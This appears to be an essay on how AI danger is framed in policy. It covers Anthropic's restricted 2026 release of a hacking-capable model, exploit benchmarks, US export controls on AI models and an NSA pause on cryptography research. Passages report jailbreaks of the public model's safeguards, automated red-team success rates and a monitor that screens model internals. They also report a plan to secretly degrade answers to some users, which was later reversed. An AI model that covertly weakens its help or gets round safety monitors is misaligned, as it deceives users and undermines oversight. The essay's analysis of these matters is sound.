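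President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results. "Regulation" made up 20% of the codes assigned to the order, and "militarization" less than 2%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, by contrast, "regulation" made up 3% and "militarization" 11%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. In most of their statements, scientists spoke for humanity as a whole. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class Aschenbrenner as an exception because he presents the United States and the "free world" as under threat from rivals.

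They prefer the language of risk because it makes cooperation and ordinary regulation easier. They point out that reporting rules like Biden's are normal for medicines and aircraft. They think a system in which the government registered and controlled every AI model above a certain level would probably require securitization first. Their sample is small and they chose the texts themselves, so the counts do not represent American opinion. Word counts also cannot show whether any audience accepted the claims.

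Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. They linked terms that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. In the EU texts, "high risk" was linked to 37% of the other terms, and the most influential terms concerned certifying products. The American texts associated safety with robustness and reliability. The Chinese texts associated *anquan*, which means both safety and security, with stability, testing and registration.

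Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words but regulate different things. That may be too strong, since a European law, an American executive order and Chinese rules on labeling AI content would differ in vocabulary even if their authors shared the same fears. But the comparison shows that alarm about AI often led to paperwork, testing and labels rather than emergency measures.

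### Rivalry with China as a reason for fewer rules

People also used national security to argue against controls. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In March 2025, when the US government was collecting proposals for a national AI plan, Google described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from state AI laws. In 2019, OpenAI had cited a different danger to justify withholding a model.

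These quotations show that the companies used the argument, but not that it changed policy. President Donald Trump had revoked Biden's order in January, two months before the submissions. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The senators could have accepted that China was a dangerous rival without agreeing that states should stop regulating AI, much as many people in Britain accepted that Saddam was dangerous but opposed the war.

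Abiri argues that sacrificing protections for a technological lead makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow companies down a great deal, and the extra speed makes the country safer. He doubts all three. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Supporters of deregulation could answer that a narrow lead makes every delay more damaging. Abiri replies that a country should not give up lasting protections for an advantage that disappears within months. The shrinking gap also suggests that capabilities spread quickly, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep one in a few hands.

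Abiri also uses alarming language, warning that deregulation will put biological weapons within everyone's reach and lead governments to deploy AI they cannot control. Both sides therefore say survival is at stake, but they disagree about whether the danger is regulation or the lack of it.

### Openness and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should make society more resilient instead of racing to develop AI or trying to stop it from spreading. Building a model with a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so a ban on proliferation would need ever stricter enforcement. It would also leave the world dependent on a few companies, and a single leak could defeat the ban.

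They think the best defenses are often outside the model. Someone who wants to trick an office worker into opening a malicious file can ask an AI to write an ordinary business email. The model has no access to the file the sender will attach, but the company's email system can scan it. They also expect that better tools for finding software flaws will help defenders, who can use them before releasing a program.

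Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposed in 2024 that people judge an open model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what attackers could already do. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks with existing tools and 110 with the help of a new open model. The model adds ten attacks, but if defenders use it to prevent 20, its release reduces the total to 90. Real numbers of this kind are hard to obtain.

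Those who favor restriction answer that nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Aschenbrenner argues that open release would give superintelligence to the Chinese government and new weapons to terrorists. Email filters would not protect anyone from an engineered virus, and a society may not get a chance to improve its defenses after a severe enough attack.

Bostrom also argues that publication becomes more likely as more people are able to decide to publish. If 20 laboratories have a dangerous model and each has a 5% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. This is a good reason to limit how many laboratories get the model, but it also means that restriction is unlikely to last once many have it. Bostrom acknowledges that openness can let more people work on countermeasures, and that a government acting on secret evidence may become dangerously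 unaccountable.

The two sides disagree less about older models. Aschenbrenner expects companies to keep releasing open models that are a couple of years behind the best ones, so that the benefits can spread. That would be safe only if two years is long enough for defenders to prepare.

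## Claude Mythos and its restricted release in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, announced a frontier model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. It let about 50 organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. In June, it released a version to the public with safeguards against dangerous uses.

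### What Anthropic claimed and what others added

Anthropic announced the access program in *Project Glasswing* (2026), where it wrote that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected such abilities to spread soon and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

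Anthropic did not claim that attack was unstoppable. In its technical report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they expected "defense capabilities will dominate" in the long run, after a difficult transition in which attackers might have the advantage if AI companies released models carelessly. They compared AI to fuzzers, which feed software millions of random inputs to see what makes it crash. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but defenders now rely on them. This is the pattern in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, and it supports restricting release only temporarily.

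The announcement also made a broader political claim, that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A model's skill at finding flaws does not establish this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports safety tests, was more restrained. It judged that catastrophic risks remained low and noted that Anthropic's safety policy had not required the company to withhold the model.

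Journalists and commentators often went further. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) said Anthropic had warned of "tens of thousands of bugs", although the company had written of thousands. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* describes a debate between people who expected such a model to cause hundreds of billions in damage and others who thought small, freely available models could do much the same. Critics accused the podcast host Rob Wiblin of alarmism over a video he made within days of the announcement. He answered in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

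### How Anthropic counted the flaws

Anthropic's researchers gave many copies of the model the same short instruction to find a security flaw in a program, and pointed each copy at a different file. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test for possible flaws, and wrote a report. Another copy then checked whether the reported flaw was real and important. A thousand such searches of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings.

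Human contractors had checked only 198 of the reports by April 7. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic's figure of thousands relies on the remaining reports being about as good, but they may not be, because the company sends the most serious findings to reviewers first.

Agreement on seriousness also does not establish the false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to exist. Anthropic did not publish an overall rate, but it partly addressed the question because most of the flaws it described were errors in how programs handle memory, which an automatic tool can confirm. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos Preview, of which one was a minor flaw and four were false alarms. Five reports are too few to estimate a rate, and the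 maintainers thought there had not been many false alarms. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Anthony Grieco, the security chief of Cisco, which had early access, said the model helped experienced staff reduce the number of false alarms.

Outsiders could not check most of the findings in April, because software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. For some, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once it releases the document, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the document existed in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the code proves nothing about the contents.

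### Who got access

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms allowed only defensive security work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and members would pay for any use beyond that. It also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

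On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet the company's security requirements, and for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic had consulted the US government about the expansion. Choosing members by their reach makes sense because a software maker that fixes a flaw protects every customer who installs the update, including small hospitals without access to the model.

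The program's roughly 200 members were still a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thought would probably need the most advanced tools. If the total were 200,000, the share would be 0.1%. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so the defenders' head start would be short.

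In October Anthropic moved the members into a larger program with three levels of access. Security teams can apply for the level that suits their work. Anthropic still runs the program, though it suggested in April that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be a better place for such work.

### Tests of the model's abilities

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a working method of abusing it. The evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to write exploits one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

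Anthropic's best-known test used flaws that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had already fixed. In April Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview had produced 181. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in June explains that the test gives a model 50 groups of crashes in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. The model must work out which crashes are useful and turn one into an exploit that reads and copies a secret. It has five tries at each group, or 250 in all.

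The table shows the June results for this test and two others. Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.8 was then Anthropic's best model outside the Mythos family. Anthropic turned off the Mythos models' safeguards for the tests.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: share of the steps toward a full exploit | 40% | 69% | 78% |
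| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |

The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hostile web page away from the rest of the computer, so the 70.8% is not the chance of taking over a Firefox user's machine. ExploitBench, designed by outside researchers, partly answers this objection by using the equivalent part of Google's Chrome with several protections switched on. The Mythos models' lead was smaller there but still large. On CyberGym the models scored almost the same, partly because all of them were close to the maximum score.

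The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

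In May, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The difference from the earlier result could easily be luck, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time would get three or fewer successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. There is better evidence of improvement on a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the newer version completed three times and no model had completed before.

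These networks were easier targets than most real ones. The model started with access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI later built a version of the test with antivirus software and other basic protections. By June no model had completed it, but the best attempts reached step 21 of 23, so the protections made the attack harder, though perhaps not by much.

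### Was Mythos overhyped?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on June 11 in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about fifteen security tests, most of which measure how well models write exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

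Some skeptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos, and in May Axios reported that outside testing put a security version of GPT-5.5 level with Mythos. Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that Glasswing members received. Several tests were also too easy to separate the best models.

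Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos's ability to find flaws. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic was paying for a great deal of searching, and a company that spends three times as much on searching may find three times as many flaws without better tools. The security startup AISLE claimed that small open-weight models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This only partly undermines Anthropic's claim, because recognizing a flaw in code already picked out is easier than finding it in a large program. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that Mythos found more than earlier tools did.

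Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that the role of humans was unclear. The complaint was fair in April. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's review have since addressed much of it as it applies to exploits, although AISI needed Anthropic's permission to use the model, and one of the four tests that contributed most to Epoch AI's result was Anthropic's own. The claim of a large advance in finding flaws has less independent support. Anthropic placed even Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk categories, which is for models that still need human help to carry out large operations.

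### Fable 5 and the hidden safeguard

On June 9 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, went to Glasswing members, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public. An automatic check monitors Fable 5's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. If a request is blocked, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but admitted that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests. The company also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

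Anthropic tested the safeguards with an automated attacker that tried to trick models into doing simple hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 57% of tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. AISI got the model to answer individual forbidden questions within a few hours. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get it to take several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get the model to complete a long one. So the safeguards made misuse slower and harder but did not rule it out.

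The visible safeguards covered cyber security, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the 319-page system card on requests for help with building frontier language models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers less useful without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher who got poor results could not have known whether the idea was bad or Anthropic had weakened the answers.

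Researchers objected within hours, and some accused Anthropic of using safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research group Fast.ai, argued that the company would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Anthropic apologized the next day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement that "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company made the safeguard visible but kept the restriction, so Opus 4.8 now handles these requests too.

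Anthropic's reasons for this restriction had little to do with cyberattacks. The system card mentions the danger of speeding up developers who lack comparable safeguards, though Anthropic was unsure how serious that danger was. In a statement for *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company also cited its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing models, and the need to protect the American lead in AI chips and software. Evidence that Mythos can write exploits does not support any of these reasons.

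### Did Anthropic take an extraordinary measure?

Anthropic's decision in April to restrict the release of Claude Mythos was at most a weak case of securitization. It was not an extraordinary measure in the Copenhagen School's sense, because companies are generally free to decide whether to sell a product, and so it broke no rule. Anthropic's warning was more serious than OpenAI's about GPT-2 and had better evidence behind it, but it was a warning of severe harm, not of the end of a state or an economy.

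The Paris School's emphasis on routine fits the later events better. Within six months, a one-time decision about a dangerous model had become application forms, access tiers, automatic screening and stored customer data. These procedures can continue without anyone repeating the original warning. They also affect people who had no say in them, such as a security researcher whose application Anthropic rejects.

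The hidden safeguard came closest to breaking a rule, since users expect a tool to do what they ask or tell them that it won't. It was also the measure that an audience managed to change. Customers and researchers could complain publicly, and Anthropic needed their business and good opinion. But they knew to object only because the company had described the safeguard in the system card.

A company's restriction also applies only to its own models. Anthropic could not stop a competitor from releasing an equally capable model without safeguards. A government can bind every developer under its jurisdiction without their consent, for example with an export-control order.

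## US government control over model releases in 2026

Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US government began helping decide who could use such models. President Donald Trump set up a voluntary system for reviewing them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic an order that led it to withdraw its two newest models worldwide.

### The order of June 2

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design the review. They would develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". The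 developer and the government would choose those partners together, whereas Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing on its own.

Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause does not stop an agency from using its existing powers, which another clause preserves.

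Much of the order concerned ordinary cyber defense. Trump told agencies to set up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relied on existing budgets, and that the review would have gaps if major developers stayed out. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could give hackers a new target. On June 5 Trump also told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, so the government would use these models as well as review them.

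### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon alerted senior White House officials on June 12 to a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. That day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a license for certain exports.

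The letter required Anthropic to get a license before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that some businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop in the middle of tasks.

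On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models only as a limited preview. The company said the government had asked it to start with a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The government cleared a broad launch in July.

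The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on Anthropic on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

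### Why lawyers called the letter novel

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

When a paralegal in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5 running in a Virginia data center, the model stays in Virginia and only its answer goes to Toronto. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely in this way was not an export, but the June letter treated it as one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that the department did not yet have that power.

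The department had also never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from the model's parameters or source code. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave him a factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that fear to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country.

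Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Courts often dismiss such cases once the disputed order is no longer in effect, which would leave unresolved whether the department could issue another letter like it. But because Lutnick warned that he might reimpose the controls, the company can argue that the court should still rule.

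### The unpublished framework

In early August the White House briefed invited companies on the finished review framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three people familiar with the discussions who said the government would not publish it. Uninvited companies did not know what was in it. Some in the industry feared these companies would stay out of a process they could not read about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Officials nevertheless planned a public event to promote the framework.

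It was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

On September 29, six AI companies signed a public accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the promises binding.

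The government may have been much stricter in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei did not name the models or say whether their developers could have released them anyway, so it is hard to tell how much power the NSA had.

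### Who had to agree

The table compares the main measures from June to September.

| Measure | Form | Legally binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | Published order to agencies | No |
| Controls on Anthropic, June 12 | Letter to one company | Yes |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, June 26 | Private request | No |
| Review framework, August | Unpublished document | No |
| White House accord, September 29 | Public promises | No |

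The Copenhagen School would expect someone to declare a mortal threat before the government took extraordinary measures. Anthropic's April warning had contributed, but the appeal that led directly to the June 12 letter was private. Amazon brought the jailbreak to officials who already had the power to act. They were the audience that mattered, because they didn't need Congress or the public to agree. The most dramatic language came on the day the controls ended, when CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

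OpenAI was the audience for the government's request about GPT-5.6, because it could legally have refused. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best products for two weeks, so its agreement is weak evidence that the government persuaded it. Altman wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

Only the letter clearly qualifies as an extraordinary measure. It departed from the department's published interpretation of the law, took effect without notice, and in practice cut off American users, who did not need a license. Most of the other measures resemble the routine security work that the Paris School studies, such as classified tests, lists of approved partners and closed briefings. These can restrict a company even when no official invokes an emergency.

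The withdrawal of the emergency order on June 30 only partly desecuritized model releases. Customers got the model back, but Anthropic, under threat of renewed controls, accepted commitments that extended to future models. The next set of rules was secret, whereas ordinary politics would have meant public rules that legislators, rival companies and users could dispute. Hansen's concern that secrecy makes an emergency harder to end applies here too.

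### The letter and Floyd's criteria

Floyd's first requirement is an objective existential threat that is sufficiently probable, and the public evidence does not show one. Mythos 5 could write exploits very well, but Anthropic judged that it still needed human help with large operations, and Fable 5's safeguards made long attacks hard to complete. Classified evidence might show a greater danger, but without it the letter fails this requirement, which is enough to make the securitization unjust under Floyd's theory. A serious but lesser danger could still justify ordinary regulation.

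The second test is easier to meet, because the people and services that depend on vulnerable software deserve protection. But Floyd also requires a political order to respect the needs of outsiders, and Lutnick at first made no exception for allied countries. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

The officials' intentions are harder to judge, and the record is consistent with sincere fear, a wish for leverage, or both. Critics suspected that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, because the Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and was trying to have courts uphold its designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". But the officials were responding to a specific security report, soon asked OpenAI for restraint too, and lifted the controls after 18 days.

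The letter does poorly on proportionality. Withdrawing Fable 5 closed off the jailbreak, but the shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from organizations that were using it to repair important software. Some American organizations regained access after two weeks, while foreign ones waited longer. If attackers had other tools, the shutdown may have hurt defenders more than attackers.

Floyd's last test is whether a milder measure would have worked. The commitments that ended the controls suggest one. On June 12, Lutnick could have asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak, watch for abuse and report it, and issued the letter only if the company refused. His defenders could reply that Anthropic might have agreed to less without the pressure of a shutdown. That is possible, but asking first would have tested this with far less disruption than shutting down every use by every customer.

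### The case for acting quickly

The best argument for the letter is that a government cannot always wait for complete evidence. Officials had just heard that the public might be able to access some of the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world. An attacker might have needed only hours, far less than the weeks or months Congress would have needed to pass a law. Shutting down a hosted model over a false alarm can also be reversed, unlike the theft of hospital records.

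Suppose an unfixed jailbreak has a 2% chance of leading to an attack that does about $10 billion in damage, as NotPetya did. The expected loss is $200 million, so a shutdown that prevents the attack but costs users $20 million a day is worth imposing for up to ten days. If engineers can fix the jailbreak in three days, the government should end the shutdown then. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument supports a short suspension much better than an open-ended one.

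Even critics accept part of the argument for executive action. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, says the June controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule them. These safeguards would still let presidents act quickly, and speed is what makes the argument for executive action persuasive.

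### Licensing and resilience

Conner mainly argues that the government created a licensing system while denying that it had. He says no single step amounted to licensing, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. As an example of the danger, he imagines officials secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, also told Semafor that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

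The events of June and July support the charge that the voluntary system was in effect a licensing system. A company that delays a product at the government's request and launches it once the government approves has in effect obtained a license. The charge is less certain for companies outside the briefings, which had no known duty to submit their models. The voluntary system also lacked some normal features of licensing, such as published standards and a way to appeal, so a formal licensing law could protect companies and the public better.

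The Stimson Center raises a different objection, that concentrating on keeping dangerous models away from attackers takes money and attention from repairing the systems they attack. A model can find flaws much faster than organizations can fix them, and the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency in its 2027 budget. The center cites an estimate that open-weight models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones, so attackers would soon have a model like Mythos anyway. It would rather spend the time on faster patching and on systems that can detect intrusions through previously unknown flaws.

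This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions for long, but the center does not show that the restrictions caused the shortage of money for defense. Writing a letter to Anthropic costs almost nothing, and the budget cut was a separate decision. The June order also included some of the defensive work the center wants, though the center considers those provisions vague. A government could restrict a model for several months and meanwhile spend more on repairs, but the restriction would be hard to justify if the government cut those repairs instead.

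### The pause in cryptography research

In the autumn the government's concern widened from model releases to research inside AI companies. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and had reported them to the government. According to a Reuters story in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the NSA then asked them and Google to pause AI research on cryptography. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had done so, Anthropic since October and Google in November. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied.

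The sources said the NSA was also considering longer-term rules. Under these rules, people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see important findings first, and companies would have to limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

Officials publicly urged action while trying to calm people. On December 2 the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The same day, it and other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply that week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an official who assured people that nobody was draining their bank accounts and that they did not need to hoard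 food. Unlike Baldwin in 1932, officials could point to a defense. The case for keeping the findings secret depends on secrecy giving people time to adopt that defense.

The case for pausing the research itself is weaker. Christopher Soghoian, a cyber security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Two laboratories found weaknesses independently, which supports his argument. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories were doing the same research and that estimate applied to it, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. Some foreign cryptographers also feared that the US government would classify their work and forbid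 them to see it.

The United States tried to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely gave up by 2000, after the knowledge had spread through academic papers and free software. That precedent is only partly relevant, because encryption has to spread widely to protect people, whereas a method of breaking it does less harm if it stays secret. The NSA could therefore have good reason to delay publication of such a method even if it cannot stop other countries from discovering it.

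Altman said in a podcast that officials were right to reserve decisions about access to such work for themselves. His company and Anthropic were more guarded in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat, and they planned to move their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

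## Who gains from saying AI attack is unstoppable, and who gains from denying it

In 2026, US government decisions affected which companies could sell their best models, which customers could use them and which agencies reviewed them. Those decisions depended partly on how dangerous officials thought the models were, so most people who argued about the danger had something to gain or lose. Each side cited the other's interests as a reason to dismiss its claims.

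### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets rules that suit it at the public's expense. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established companies support strict rules because these keep out newcomers. Suppose a safety review costs $5 million for each new model. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily afford one, but a startup with $10 million would spend half its revenue on it. The large company might gladly pay for its own reviews if the requirement removed competitors.

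*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. A good rule that a company lobbied for is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials devised on their own. Lobbying to weaken rules can also count. The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for the paper worried mostly about missing or weak regulation, and 15 of them said that companies influence which problems policymakers discuss.

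*Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article, explains why AI is especially prone to regulatory capture. The technology changes quickly, and the few companies that hold most of the resources know far more about it than regulators do. Officials who recognize their own ignorance ask for advice from companies that have a stake in the answer.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral and commercial interests can support the same rule. Baptists campaigned for laws against Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers sold more when the legal shops closed. Politicians could please both groups while mentioning only the moral reasons. The writer Willie Morris, who grew up in Mississippi when the state banned alcohol, remembered a bootlegger's son whose Buick had bumper stickers urging people to "vote dry".

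The R Street Institute applies this model to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. It helps explain why some coalitions succeed, but it does not show that the two groups work together. They may want the same rule for separate reasons, or the bootleggers may be paying for the Baptists' campaign. Only such payments would suggest that money had shaped the moral argument, and even then alcohol might still be harmful. Yandle's model is also a reason to look for a rule that serves the moral purpose without the private profit. A tax on Sunday sales, for example, could reduce drinking without sending customers to bootleggers. For AI, published safety standards that any developer can meet might serve the same purpose as a list of approved companies.

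### Who gains when people believe the claim

**Developers of closed models** keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. If officials decide that nobody can safely publish the parameters of a powerful model, these developers lose some of their cheapest competitors. Saying that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. Each developer gains most if people think AI is safe only under its control. If officials instead conclude that no safeguard works, they might stop the developer from selling its model too.

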